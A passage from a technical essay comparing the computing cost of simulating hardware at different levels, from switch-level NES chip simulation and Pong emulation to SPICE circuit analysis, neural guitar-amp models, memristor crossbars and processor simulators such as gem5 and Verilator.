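The 418 updates also come in about 12 rounds, and each round depends on the one before. That leaves about 35 updates per round, each taking around 18 billionths of a second. Two threads would have to synchronize after every round, which takes longer than the work they share. AprVisual's *Why the "obvious" speedups don't work* explains that a graphics processor is fast when it has thousands of independent calculations to do at once, and each round here has far too few. The graphics version and the generated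 program also recomputed parts of the circuit that hadn't changed, which slowed them further. The generated program was also huge, and a processor slows down when its instructions no longer fit in its fastest memory.

Li tested these methods on one kind of processor and expects that some could work on future processors with larger fast memories. But the Visual NES programmer also found that threads mostly interfered with each other and that elaborate data structures slowed the program down. AprVisual and Visual NES both gained most from storing the same data in less space.

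The event-driven method still does some unnecessary work, since 80% of the updates leave the node unchanged. Li removed about a fifth of all updates by proving in advance that they couldn't change anything. An early attempt skipped some necessary updates, and the simulated console showed a black screen.

In a busier circuit, where most nodes changed at every step, recomputing all of them would waste little work and would suit a graphics processor well. Programmers who simulate networks of neurons also have to choose between recomputing everything and recomputing only what changed.

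### Why the circuit has no natural order

A simulator could avoid repeated updates by computing the nodes in a fixed order, each after everything that affects it. That works for the 32-bit adder because its gates pass signals in only one direction.

The NES chips also contain many *pass transistors*. As NESdev Wiki's *Visual circuit tutorial* explains, a pass transistor carries current between two nodes. When it is on, either node can set the value of the other, so a simulator cannot safely compute either one first. Many pass transistors connect to buses, shared wires that carry data between distant parts of a chip. If two registers can each affect a bus and be affected by it, they can also affect each other.

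Li traced these connections and found that about 94.5% of the netlist is one block in which every node can affect every other by some route. Most of these routes are off at any given moment, and the groups of nodes that are actually connected have only about 1.4 members on average. But a fixed update order would have to be right for every combination of switches being on or off, and no such order exists inside the block. Li tried sorting the updates as far as possible anyway, which removed 1.3% of them but made the program 15% slower.

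The order also affects the result. When a group is floating, AprVisual gives it the value held by the node with the largest capacitance (*perfect6502* ignores capacitance), and that value depends on what has already happened in the same half-cycle. When Li stopped the simulation after a limited number of rounds, the change affected only a fraction of a percent of the activity, but within 1,000 half-cycles the simulated console was in the wrong state.

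### What raising the level saves

Together, Li's improvements made AprVisual about 5.6 times as fast as a direct copy of the original Visual6502 program on the same computer. Simulating instructions instead of transistors makes a simulator hundreds or thousands of times as fast.

According to AprVisual, Li's software could automatically turn about 98.9% of the chip into logic and registers, one level above switches, but none of the simulators built on that result was faster than the switch-level one. The event-driven program was already working on groups of one or two nodes, and a logic gate isn't much bigger. An instruction-level emulator is fast because one line of code replaces the activity of hundreds of nodes over several clock cycles, but someone has to understand the chip well enough to write that line.

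Li decided against moving to a higher-level model, partly because it would mean writing parts of it by hand, but mainly because the project aimed to simulate the hardware exactly. As with the 6502, the only authoritative record of these chips is the silicon itself. The 2C02's memory for moving objects, for example, consists of about 2,300 nodes that hold electric charge. In a higher-level model, a programmer would have to describe how this memory behaves, and Li argues that the result would document "the modeller's beliefs, not the chip".

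A contributor to *Transistor level emulation* disagrees. He thinks transistor-level simulation is useful for investigating behaviour that nobody understands yet, but once programmers understand it, they can reproduce the result directly and skip "all of the internal bit-flipping". This is clearly better for someone who wants to play the games. But Li wants evidence of what the chips do, including things nobody has noticed, and a model that contains only known behaviour can't provide it.

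### Pong

Atari's *Pong* (1972), a table-tennis game with two paddles, a ball and a score, is much simpler than any NES game. Yet in 2011 it took more computing power to emulate than any SNES game.

*Pong* has no processor and no program. It consists of 66 basic logic chips wired together, according to Atari HQ. Slides from Columbia University (2013) describe one piece of the wiring, which helps to control the ball's horizontal movement. It takes three signals, M (the ball should move), L (left) and R (right), and produces two, A and B. A is the same as M. B is 0 when the ball should move right and 1 otherwise. A modern program would move the ball horizontally with a single addition to the number that holds its position.

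An NES emulator can run a game quickly because the cartridge contains a list of instructions. *Pong* has no such list, so unMAMEd's *non-CPU based Games* concludes that an emulator has to reproduce the circuits themselves. The only alternative is to write a new game that looks like *Pong*.

DICE, the Discrete Integrated Circuit Emulator, first released in 2008, simulates the electronics of *Pong*. Near's 2011 article, as quoted in a MetaFilter discussion (The Devil Tesla, *The world of perfect video game emulation*, 2011), put its speed at 5 to 10 frames per second on a 3 GHz processor, compared with about 60 for the original. Near described DICE as working at the transistor level, but Emulation General Wiki says it emulates the logic components on the circuit board, which is a less detailed model. Near blamed the slowness on simulating the delay of every component. *Pong* has no software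 to wait for a result, so the game depends on when each signal arrives.

At those speeds, DICE used 300 to 600 million host cycles per frame. A directly written *Pong* might need a few hundred instructions per frame to move the ball and paddles and check for collisions, which suggests an overhead factor of around a million. If the program also draws every dot of the 455-by-262 picture one at a time, it needs perhaps 300,000 instructions, and the factor falls to between 1,000 and 2,000. Both factors are rough estimates, but they show how much the overhead depends on which parts of the job the direct program has to do.

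DICE version 0.9, from 2014, needed at least a mid-range gaming computer to run at full speed, but Libretro's documentation for a current version lists the requirements as "Minimal" and gives a frame rate of about 60 frames per second. Users have to start *Pong* with an empty dummy file, because the emulator requires a game file and *Pong* has no program to put in one.

The original *Pong* board also has six known bugs, according to Silicon Chip. The home versions, which put the circuit on a single chip, had larger paddles and score digits. A newly written *Pong* could leave out the bugs and use a different paddle size, and most players would accept it as the same game. To reproduce the 1972 machine accurately, bugs included, a programmer has only the circuit to work from.

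## Analog circuits: solving equations to reproduce a filter

A switch-level simulation can treat every voltage in the 6502 as high or low. But in an *analog* circuit, such as a guitar amplifier or a radio, the voltage on a wire is the signal, and a change of a few thousandths of a volt may be part of the sound. Simulating an analog circuit from its parts requires a circuit-level program such as SPICE, which engineers have used since the 1970s.

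Some analog circuits do very simple mathematics. A circuit that removes the high frequencies from a recording does a job that an ordinary program can do with three arithmetic operations per sample of sound. This makes it easy to compare the arithmetic needed for the job with the arithmetic needed to simulate the circuit.

### How SPICE works

An example circuit has three components. A 1,000-ohm resistor connects the input to the output, and a 0.159-microfarad capacitor and a diode each connect the output to ground. A diode lets current flow mostly in one direction, and guitar distortion pedals use diodes to flatten the peaks of the sound. With v volts across it, this diode carries 10^-14 × (e^(v/0.025) − 1) amperes.

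The circuit's nodes are the input, the output and ground, which is at zero volts by definition. Plexim's *How PLECS Spice Works* calls the relation between a component's current and its voltage its *branch equation*. SPICE combines these equations as follows:

1. **Write an equation for every node.** By Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out. The example has one unknown voltage, v, at the output, so it has one equation: the resistor's current equals the capacitor's current plus the diode's.
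2. **Fill in the components.** If the input voltage is x, the resistor's current is (x − v)/R. The diode's current is the exponential above. The capacitor's is C times the rate at which v is changing.
3. **Cut time into steps.** Over a short step of length h, the rate of change is roughly the new voltage minus the old one, divided by h. The equation now contains no rates of change, only ordinary algebra.
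4. **Guess, and replace curves with straight lines.** The exponential prevents SPICE from solving the equation directly. SPICE guesses v, replaces the diode's curve with the straight line that touches it at the guess, and solves that easier equation for a better guess. This is Newton's method.
5. **Solve for all the nodes together.** A circuit with many nodes has many straight-line equations that share unknowns. SPICE puts them in a matrix, which is mostly zeros because each node touches only a few components, and solves for all the voltages at once.
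6. **Repeat until the answer stops changing.** SPICE then moves on to the next time step and starts again from step 3.

Suppose the input has been at 5 volts for long enough that the capacitor has stopped charging, and the first guess for v is 0.7 volts. At that voltage the diode would carry 14.5 milliamperes, but the resistor delivers only 4.3, so the guess is too high. Four rounds of Newton's method give 0.6825, 0.6725, 0.6700 and 0.66985 volts, and the fifth changes the answer by less than a millionth of a volt. By default, SPICE accepts an answer when successive voltages and currents agree to within 0.1% plus a tiny fixed allowance (Kapre and DeHon, 2009, *Performance Comparison of Single-Precision SPICE Model-Evaluation*). The fourth round passes this test for voltage but not for current, so the example takes five rounds.

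In normal running, SPICE starts each step from the previous step's answer, which is usually close, so it needs fewer rounds. It also adjusts the length of each step, shortening it when some voltage is changing quickly. The whole circuit shares one step, so a single fast transistor can force short steps on hundreds of slow ones.

### What one transistor costs

The diode's equation fits on one line, but a modern transistor's equations have hundreds of terms. Kapre and DeHon compiled several standard models into arithmetic and counted the operations needed to evaluate one component once. In the totals below, each square root, exponential or logarithm counts as one operation, although a processor takes longer to compute these than an addition.

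| Model | Operations per evaluation |
|---|---|
| Diode | 19 |
| Bipolar transistor, simple model | 71 |
| MOS transistor, BSIM4 | 642 |
| MOS transistor, BSIM3 | 1,057 |
| Bipolar transistor, Mextram | 2,809 |
| MOS transistor, PSP | 3,970 |

Digital chips use MOS transistors, while audio circuits often use bipolar transistors. SPICE evaluates every transistor in every round of Newton's method at every time step. *Fast Circuit Simulation on Graphics Processing Units*, by Gulati, Croix and colleagues, reports that these evaluations can easily number in the billions and take about 75% of SPICE's running time.

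These evaluations accounted for 93% of the floating-point operations on Kapre and DeHon's memory circuits, but only 54 to 71% of the time. Solving the matrix takes little arithmetic but many fetches from scattered memory locations, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

The earlier circuit-level estimate for a 32-bit adder optimistically assumed 100 operations per transistor and one round per step. With BSIM4's 642 operations per transistor and three rounds per step, the total rises from 58 million to about 1.1 billion operations.

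In *EEspice*, Bao and Chitnis (2026) timed an even larger case, a 64-bit adder with 1,792 transistors, built from the same 28-transistor full adders. Ngspice, a free version of SPICE, took 33 seconds on a 64-core workstation to run about 50,000 rounds of Newton's method, spending 18 of them evaluating transistor equations. That is about 0.2 millionths of a second per transistor per round. At 642 operations per transistor per round, the evaluations come to roughly 57 billion operations.

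Bao and Chitnis pulsed only the lowest bit of one input and held all the other input bits at zero. As in the 32-bit example, an event-driven gate simulation would need only a few updates each time the bit changes. Ngspice mostly recalculated transistors whose voltages stayed the same. If the pulse rose and fell once, the circuit did two additions, and the overhead factor is nearly 30 billion. Bao and Chitnis chose how much time to simulate, and a shorter run would have lowered the factor, but it would still have had to be long enough for the adder to settle.

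More cores are of limited help. They can evaluate different transistors' equations independently, but the results all go into the same matrix, and two cores must not change the same entry simultaneously. Bao and Chitnis sorted the transistors into groups that share no nodes. The adder's transistors share so many nodes that this took 896 groups, and the evaluations took 127 seconds instead of 18. Inserting thousands of tiny resistors to separate the transistors cut the evaluations to 3.6 seconds, but the extra nodes raised the matrix-solving time from about 4 seconds to 30.

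A transistor model that takes less computation helps more. In *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization*, Novkin and Amrouch (2026) trained small neural networks to replace the equations of a transistor from a 3-nanometre process. The smaller version has two networks, one for current and one for electric charge, with about 220 adjustable numbers in total. Newton's method needs both the height and the slope of each curve, so they trained the networks on the slopes too. Simulations ran up to 10 times faster on a 5,270-transistor divider and up to 43 times faster on a 4,004-transistor ring of gates. Over 1,701 simulations of small logic circuits, the average error was 0.06% for delays and 0.33% for power. The networks are valid only for the type of transistor and the range of voltages they were trained on.

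### A low-pass filter

Without its diode, the three-component circuit is a *low-pass filter* made of a resistor and a capacitor. The capacitor takes time to charge through the resistor, so the output follows slow changes in the input and smooths out fast ones. With these values, the filter begins to cut frequencies above about 1,000 Hz.

The usual program for this job keeps a running output y and, for each new sample x of the sound, computes

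y[n] = y[n−1] + a(x[n] − y[n−1])

This moves the output a fixed fraction a of the way towards the input. Each sample takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. Digital audio often has 48,000 samples per second, so the filter needs 144,000 FLOP/s.

The same formula comes out of SPICE's method. Kirchhoff's law for the output node, with the capacitor's rate of change cut into steps, is

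(x[n] − y[n])/R = C(y[n] − y[n−1])/h

Solving for y[n] gives the program's formula, with a = h/(RC + h). At 48,000 steps per second, a is about 0.116. There is only one unknown voltage, and a resistor's branch equation is linear, so solving for the voltage doesn't require repeatedly refining a guess. Simulating the circuit at this step length is therefore the same computation as the filter program, and the overhead factor is about 1, though a general-purpose simulator would add some bookkeeping.

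Up to about 12,000 Hz, the program's output stays within half a decibel of the circuit's, a barely audible difference. At 20,000 Hz, it is 2 decibels too loud. Taking ten shorter steps per sample would remove most of this error but would require ten times as many operations.

### The same filter with an amplifier

A bare resistor and capacitor make a poor filter in practice, because the output voltage drops when the next device draws current. Engineers often add an *operational amplifier*, a standard chip whose output holds its voltage when something draws current. A simple one has about 20 transistors. The amplifier doesn't change the filtering, so a direct program still needs 144,000 FLOP/s.

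A simulation that includes the amplifier's transistors needs far more. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The simple bipolar model takes 71 operations, so 20 transistors take about 1,400.
- The amplifier has around 25 nodes, and solving the mostly empty matrix takes about 600 operations. This is a guess.
- Newton's method takes three rounds per time step, also a guess.
- The amplifier's internal voltages can change within about a microsecond, so SPICE takes a million steps per second.

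Each round then takes 2,000 operations and each step 6,000, for a total of 6 billion FLOP/s. The overhead factor is about 42,000. Two of the assumptions matter most:

| Transistor model | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 48,000 | 0.29 billion | 2,000 |
| Simple | 1 million | 6 billion | 42,000 |
| Mextram | 1 million | 170 billion | 1.2 million |

The first row is possible because SPICE's time-stepping methods stay stable even when the steps last longer than the amplifier's fastest changes. SPICE can take long steps if the sound is smooth and the user doesn't need to know what happens between steps.

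The simulation of the bare circuit has only one variable, the output, which the listener needs. The amplifier adds about two dozen voltages that keep the output steady. In a good amplifier, the output barely depends on these voltages, but the simulation still calculates all of them many times per sample.

An engineer who understands the amplifier can leave these voltages out. In *A Comparison of Virtual Analog Modelling Techniques for Desktop and Embedded Implementations*, Chowdhury (2020) did this for the tone control of the Klon Centaur, a 1990s guitar pedal. He treated the amplifier chip as ideal and turned the remaining resistors and single capacitor into a formula that needs about five operations per sample. The program's response closely matched the circuit's. The formula would be wrong if a player pushed the chip beyond its normal range, but a transistor-level simulation might still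 be accurate. The simulation also predicts noise and small errors in the output, which the chip's designer needs to know.

### Guitar amplifiers that networks learned to imitate

Guitarists like amplifiers that distort the sound, and the distortion comes from valves, diodes and transistors working outside the range where simple formulas hold. Listeners hear the effects of this nonlinear behaviour, so a programmer can't ignore it. Several groups have instead trained neural networks on recordings of an amplifier's input and output, with no information about the circuit. Neuroscientists have used the same approach with detailed models of single neurons.

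Wright, Damskägg and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Guitar Amplifier Emulation with Deep Learning*, trained convolutional and recurrent networks on two valve amplifiers, the Mesa Boogie 5:50 Plus and the more heavily distorting Blackstar HT-5 Metal. Less than three minutes of guitar recording was enough for each amplifier. A *convolutional* network calculates each output sample from roughly the most recent 2,000 input samples. A *recurrent* network processes one sample at a time and keeps a short list of numbers as its memory.

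They measured accuracy with the *error-to-signal ratio*, the energy of the error divided by the energy of the true sound. Energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a ratio of 1% means that the voltage is typically off by 10%. They also had fourteen people rate the sound from 0 to 100 and discarded the ratings of five who often failed to recognise the original.

| Network | Error: Blackstar, Mesa | Rating: Blackstar, Mesa | Speed (real time = 1) | FLOP/s (estimate) |
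|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 32 cells | 4.2%, 0.68% | 80, 93 | 8.3 | 0.4 billion |
| Recurrent, 96 cells | 1.8%, 0.20% | 90, 98 | 2.5 | 3.3 billion |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 2.8%, 0.64% | 75, 97 | 1.9 | 1.5 billion |
| Convolutional, 18 layers | 0.32%, 0.29% | 93, 97 | 1.1 | 2.8 billion |

The last column counts one multiplication and one addition per network weight for each of 44,100 samples per second. For the Mesa amplifier, listeners gave the two larger networks a perfect 100 in about 80% of the trials, which means they often couldn't hear any difference between the network and the amplifier.

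In *End-to-End Amp Modeling*, Juvela, Damskägg and colleagues (2024) compared a learned model of the Matchless DC-30, a valve amplifier with five knobs, with a SPICE simulation of it. They built a robot to turn the knobs and record the results, since ten positions per knob would give 100,000 combinations. They trained a recurrent network with 32 cells on about 4.5 hours of recordings. They also worked out the amplifier's circuit diagram, measured its components and simulated it in LTspice, a widely used version of SPICE. Thirty expert listeners rated five clips, and their ratings of the network and the simulation did not differ statistically significantly.

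The network could run in real time, but LTspice took several hours for each clip. Juvela and colleagues don't give the clips' length, but if a clip lasted ten seconds and took three hours, the simulation ran about 1,100 times slower than real time. The 32-cell network that Wright and colleagues timed ran 8.3 times faster than real time, which would make it about 9,000 times faster than the simulation. The two programs ran on different computers, and the ratio could be several times larger or smaller.

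This also suggests that the estimate of 6 billion FLOP/s for a 20-transistor amplifier is low. A desktop processor can do that much arithmetic in a few seconds at most, while LTspice apparently needed about 1,000 seconds for each second of sound. Either its time steps were much shorter than a microsecond, or it spent most of its time on work other than arithmetic.

A learned network doesn't always save much computing. Chowdhury modelled the whole Klon Centaur pedal twice, once with equations derived by hand for each part of the circuit and once with a small recurrent network for the distorting part. The hand-derived version took about 0.067 seconds to compute each second of sound and the network version about 0.05, so both could easily run live. They sounded very similar, though the network slightly dulled the high notes. A hand-derived model can be this fast because its author chooses which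 details to keep. Juvela and colleagues warn that such models become too slow to run in real time for circuits with many capacitors and distorting components that influence each other.

Chowdhury trained the network on a SPICE simulation of the pedal because an original Klon Centaur costs more than 1,500 dollars. Damskägg, Juvela and colleagues did the same for a four-valve Fender Bassman preamplifier in *Deep Learning for Tube Amplifier Emulation* (2018). They ran four hours of sound through SPICE to train a network with about 30,000 parameters, which reproduced SPICE's output three times faster than real time with errors of 0.32 to 2.0%. A network of about 600 parameters ran twice as fast, but its error was 11% at the loudest, most distorted setting. In both projects, the SPICE simulation had to run only once to produce the training data, and the network could then be used without it.

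The substitutes now need less computation. Sato and Silverstein (2026), in *WaveNet-Style Guitar Amplifier Model Pruning for Real-Time iOS Deployment*, began with a convolutional network of 21,913 parameters, which was too slow to run live on an iPhone. During training they gradually removed the weights that mattered least, until 90% were gone. The remaining network, with about 2,800 parameters, needs roughly 0.3 billion FLOP/s and uses about 60% of the time available on an iPhone 16 Pro. Its error-to-signal ratio stayed below 0.034% for three amplifiers and a distortion pedal. Removing 90% of the weights all at once after training ruined the sound. The network doesn't reproduce the original equipment's hum and noise, and it did worst with long reverberation, because the echoes last longer than the stretch of sound it takes into account.

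Neural Amp Modeler, a free program that many guitarists use, has changed in the same way. In *Slimmable NAM* (2025), Atkinson, the program's creator, trained networks at randomly chosen widths so that a musician can shrink one with a slider, trading accuracy for speed without retraining. A 2026 redesign has full and light versions, and its developers ran the light one on half the capacity of a 3-dollar chip, according to TONE3000's *NAM A2*.

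Nobody knows the fewest operations needed to reproduce a guitar amplifier to a listener's satisfaction. Each network that passes a listening test sets an upper limit on that number, and the limit keeps falling. The plain filter can be computed directly with a three-operation formula, so using a network for it would be wasteful. Even Sato and Silverstein's network takes about 2,000 times as many operations as the formula.

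### A grid of resistors that multiplies

Another analog circuit multiplies and adds, as computers do constantly. It is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires, called a *crossbar*, with a resistor at each crossing. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its *conductance*, which is 1 divided by its resistance. If we apply voltages to the rows and hold the columns at zero volts, each resistor multiplies its row's voltage by its conductance, and each column adds up the currents that reach it.

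A grid of conductances can multiply a matrix by a vector, the main operation in neural networks. Suppose the grid has two rows and two columns, with conductances of 1 and 2 millisiemens along the first row and 3 and 4 along the second. Applying 0.2 volts to the first row and 0.1 to the second produces a current of 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 milliamperes in the first column and 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 milliamperes in the second. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) uses SPICE to confirm this on a grid of the same size built from *memristors*, components whose resistance can be set electrically and then stays fixed.

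An ideal grid with N rows and N columns does N² multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2N² operations. A program that simulates the ideal grid applies Ohm's law at each crossing and adds up the currents in each column, which also takes about 2N² operations. The overhead factor is 1, as it was for the resistor and capacitor.

In a real grid the wires have resistance too. Voltage drops along each row, so the far resistors get less than they should, and the column voltages rise slightly above zero. *A Reconfigurable Low Power High Throughput Architecture for Deep Network Training* (2016) describes a grid of M rows and N columns as having MN memristors, 2MN segments of wire and 2MN unknown voltages. Its program starts by setting every row to its input voltage and every column to zero, calculates the currents, corrects the voltages, and repeats until they settle. If each crossing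 takes 20 operations per pass and the grid needs 100 passes, both of which are guesses, simulating an N-by-N grid takes 2,000N² operations, 1,000 times as many as the multiplication itself.

Measured times suggest a larger gap. For a 32-by-32 grid, *XbarSim* (2024) reports 270 milliseconds for SPICE and 5 milliseconds for a specialised simulator. The multiplication takes 2,048 operations, or about 0.2 microseconds on a host that performs 10^10 per second. SPICE is therefore about 1.3 million times slower than the multiplication, and the specialised simulator about 25,000 times slower. SPICE probably spends some of its time starting up and reading the netlist, which would matter less in a longer job.

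A simulator can avoid much of this computation. As long as every part obeys Ohm's law, each output current is still a weighted sum of the input voltages, with slightly different weights. The simulator can solve the full grid once to find these weights, then multiply by them for each input, which takes 2N² operations. *Mitigate Parasitic Resistance in Resistive Crossbar-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applies a related idea to hardware design, setting the memristors to conductances that compensate for the resistance of the wires, crossings, inputs and outputs.

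The saving disappears if the weights change, as they do while a neural network is trained on the grid. The equations must be solved again after each change, and for large grids SPICE took about a day per training iteration, compared with under a minute for the dedicated program from 2016. *Technology Aware Training in Memristive Neuromorphic Systems based on non-ideal Synaptic Crossbars* (2017) avoids SPICE during training with an approximate formula, which it first checks against a full solution.

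Real memristors don't quite obey Ohm's law either. In the 2026 SPICE model, a memristor at a low setting carries 5.6 times as much current when the voltage rises from 0.1 to 0.5 volts, instead of 5 times. The outputs are therefore not exact weighted sums of the inputs, and a faithful simulation has to go back to Newton's method for every input.

### When the equation is the task

The resistor and capacitor obey a differential equation that gives the output's rate of change from its present value. Before digital computers were fast, engineers built analog circuits to solve such equations. If that is the circuit's purpose, a program that simulates the circuit by solving its equation does the same job, and the amount of computation it needs depends on the precision the user wants.

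Suppose the input jumps from 0 to 1 volt and we want the output 159 microseconds later, the circuit's natural time scale. The exact answer is 0.632 volts. The table shows several ways to compute it, each with three operations per step. The error is a percentage of the 1 volt that the output eventually reaches.

| Method | Steps | Operations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE steps as described above | 10 | 30 | 1.8% |
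| The same | 100 | 300 | 0.18% |
| The same | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.018% |
| Trapezoidal rule, which averages the start and end of each step | 10 | 30 | 0.03% |
| Exact solution, with a = 1 − 1/e | 1 | 3 | rounding only |

With the simplest method, ten times the precision takes ten times the work. The trapezoidal rule, which SPICE normally uses, is more accurate with 10 steps than the simplest method is with 100. The last row is possible only because this equation has a known solution for a constant input, while the equations for most circuits with diodes or transistors do not.

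The physical circuit is also inexact. A resistor within 1% of its nominal value and a capacitor within 5% could together put the output off by about 2%. Thirty operations are therefore enough for a simulation that only has to be as accurate as the hardware, and reducing the error to 0.018% gives more accuracy than the circuit does. In a chaotic circuit, small errors grow exponentially, so neither a simulation at any practical precision nor a second copy of the circuit will reproduce the waveform for long.

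The exception covers only the equation the user wants solved. Analog computers used amplifiers to integrate, and simulating the transistors in those amplifiers would bring back the overhead of tens of thousands.

The guitar amplifiers are a less clear case, because their sound comes from the equations of the valves, and solving those equations could be considered the task. Even so, much of the extra computation goes into precision that nobody can hear. By default, SPICE refines its solution until successive answers agree to within 0.1%, whereas listeners accepted a network whose voltage was typically off by 4 or 5% (equivalent to the Mesa's 0.20% error-to-signal ratio).

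Chip designers do need exact voltages and delays, because a processor may fail at its intended speed if a signal arrives a few percent later than predicted. Even then, some of SPICE's arithmetic was avoidable, since simulations with Novkin and Amrouch's networks gave nearly the same delays with much less of it.

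## Modern chips: what engineers pay to simulate a processor before it is built

A modern processor has billions of transistors, so engineers solve circuit equations only for small pieces of it. To test the rest, they use simulators that track less detail but cover more of the chip. They have to find mistakes before manufacture because nobody can rewire a finished chip. According to *CCSS* (2025), simulation takes more than 24% of a chip's development time, but only 14% of designs in 2024 worked on the first try.

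### Instructions and their timing

The fastest method is *functional emulation*, which is instruction-level emulation that ignores timing. QEMU, a widely used functional emulator, translates a program's instructions into the host's own, as *beebjit* does. It runs at close to the speed of real hardware, according to *Scaling Architectural Simulation to Giga Instructions Per Second* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can use functional emulation to check that software gives the right answers, but not to find out how fast a new processor would be.

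A *cycle-level* simulator such as gem5 predicts how fast a processor will run a program by tracking, in every clock cycle, which stage each instruction has reached, which instructions are waiting for data, and which data are in fast memory. It still adds numbers with the host's own add instruction. Shen and colleagues give gem5's speed as 0.01 to 0.1 million instructions per second, or 100,000 to a million times slower than real hardware. *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) reports an average of 0.11 million, which is about 36,000 host cycles per simulated instruction on a 4 GHz host. If the host ran the same program directly, it would often complete at least one instruction per cycle, so the simulation is at least tens of thousands of times slower.

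*Toward Reproducible and Standardized Computer Architecture Simulation with gem5* (2025) has timings for much longer runs. One is a fluid-dynamics benchmark simulated on three processors with different instruction sets:

| Simulated processor | Time on the simulated processor | Time on the host | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 351 seconds | 34 days | 8,500 |
| x86 | 637 seconds | 39 days | 5,300 |
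| RISC-V | 915 seconds | 34 days | 3,200 |

The Arm and RISC-V runs took about the same time on the host, but the slowdown is much smaller for RISC-V because the simulated RISC-V processor was slower.

Much of gem5's work is updating the state of the whole processor in every cycle, even when little has changed. GIPSim, a simulator built by Shen and colleagues, instead calculates each instruction's earliest start time from when its inputs will be ready and when the part of the processor it needs will be free. This raises the speed to 13.8 million instructions per second on one host core.

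GIPSim can also use many cores to simulate a single one. It first uses QEMU to record everything the program does, then cuts the recording into pieces. Each host core estimates what the simulated processor's fast memory would have contained at the start of a different piece, then replays that piece. With 96 cores, GIPSim reaches 1,010 million instructions per second, excluding recording time. This reduces the slowdown 73-fold but not the overhead factor, because the 96 cores together do slightly more work per instruction than one core does alone.

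GIPSim's predicted running times differ from gem5's by about 7.4% on average, but in the 2024 comparison, gem5's own predictions for Intel's Skylake design differed from the real hardware by 87% on average. This is partly because gem5 breaks complicated instructions into different internal steps than the real processor does.

Simulating a graphics processor (GPU) this way is even slower, because a GPU does so much work per second. *Parallelizing a modern GPU simulator* (2025) cites slowdowns of 44,000 times for one simulator and 480,000 times for another.

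### Registers, gates and voltages

Engineers write a chip's design as *register-transfer* code. Registers hold values from one clock cycle to the next, and the code specifies how to calculate each register's next value from the present ones. A register-transfer simulator computes all of these values every cycle. It simulates the design itself, whereas gem5 simulates a programmer's model of it.

Verilator, the most widely used open-source program of this kind, translates the design into C++. It can compute everything in a fixed order, which Li found impossible for the NES chips. A register changes only at the clock tick, so Verilator can treat its old and new values as two separate nodes, which breaks the loops in the circuit.

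*GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed Verilator on four processor designs as each booted Linux. The first came from an undergraduate, and the last, XiangShan, is an advanced open-source processor. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the host's 3.6 GHz clock.

| Design | Nodes (registers and logic units) | Simulated cycles per second | Host cycles per simulated cycle | Host cycles per node |
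|---|---|---|---|---|
| stuCore | 9,933 | 900,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Rocket | 234,807 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 0.5 |
| BOOM | 571,038 | 9,000 | 400,000 | 0.7 |
| XiangShan | 6,218,427 | 900 | 4 million | 0.6 |

The work per node hardly changes as designs grow, so the work per simulated cycle grows almost in proportion to the size of the design. Simulating one cycle of Rocket takes about as many host cycles as *perfect6502* needs for one cycle of the 6502, although Rocket is far larger. Register-transfer simulation takes less work per transistor because one node can be a whole 64-bit addition, which the host does in one instruction.

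Assuming a finished XiangShan would run at 2 GHz, Verilator's slowdown would be about 2.2 million, so simulating one second of the chip's operation would take 26 days. The overhead factor is about 4 million if the host would need roughly as many cycles as XiangShan to run the same program.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues found that only 4.61% of XiangShan's nodes needed recomputing in a typical cycle of one benchmark. An earlier simulator, ESSENT, gave each node a marker showing whether its inputs had changed, and skipped the nodes whose inputs hadn't. But checking millions of markers takes time, and on XiangShan these checks made up 82% of the branch instructions the host executed. Chen and colleagues' simulator, GSIM, uses one marker for each group of nodes that tend to change together. It also removes redundant nodes and splits long numbers when different parts of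 the circuit use different bits. It started Linux on XiangShan 7.34 times faster than Verilator and ran a benchmark on Rocket 19.94 times faster.

At that speed, GSIM takes about 540,000 host cycles to simulate each XiangShan cycle. If 4.61% of the nodes were active, that would be roughly two host cycles per active node. Better methods of skipping inactive nodes can't save much more, and the slowdown would still be about 300,000-fold.

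Software later converts the register-transfer code into gates, and engineers simulate those gates, including their delays, to check the result. This takes many more updates. For example, a 64-bit ripple-carry adder is one node in register-transfer code but has 320 gates. Gates also have different delays, so these simulators are usually event-driven. *Manticore* (2023) reports that researchers used GPUs to speed up event-driven simulation by orders of magnitude, to between 5,000 and 37,000 cycles per second. That implies that the ordinary programs they started from ran at a few hundred cycles per second or fewer, though the speed depends heavily on the size of the design.

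Simulating a whole modern chip at the circuit level is impractical. At the speed Bao and Chitnis measured for their adder, one round of Newton's method for 80 billion transistors would take over four hours. With 100 time steps per clock cycle and three rounds per step, one cycle would take nearly two months, not counting the time to solve the matrix.

The table lists the levels together. The slowdowns for the last three rows assume a 2 GHz chip.

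| Level | What the simulation tracks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (QEMU) | Registers and memory after each instruction | Close to 1 |
| Cycle-level (gem5) | The progress of each instruction in each cycle | 3,000 to 1 million |
| Register-transfer (Verilator) | Every register and logic unit in each cycle | 2,000 to 2 million, depending on the design |
| Gates with delays | Every gate, whenever its inputs change | Probably millions |
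| Circuit (SPICE) | Every voltage and current | About 10^16 for 80 billion transistors (estimate) |

### Hosts built for simulation

Spreading a simulation over many host cores works better for large modern designs than for the NES, because each core has more work to do before it must exchange results with the others. *Parendi* (2024) reports that Verilator can run more than 20 times faster on large designs when it uses many threads. The Parendi simulator spreads the work over more than a thousand small cores of a chip built for AI, and runs about 2.8 times faster than Verilator on average. The speed of both programs is limited by the need to synchronize the cores and move data between them.

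GPUs are useful mainly when engineers simulate the same design on thousands of different inputs. *CCSS* reports speed-ups of up to 40 times over ordinary processors for 64,000 parallel runs, but in other cases GPUs can be up to ten times slower than Verilator.

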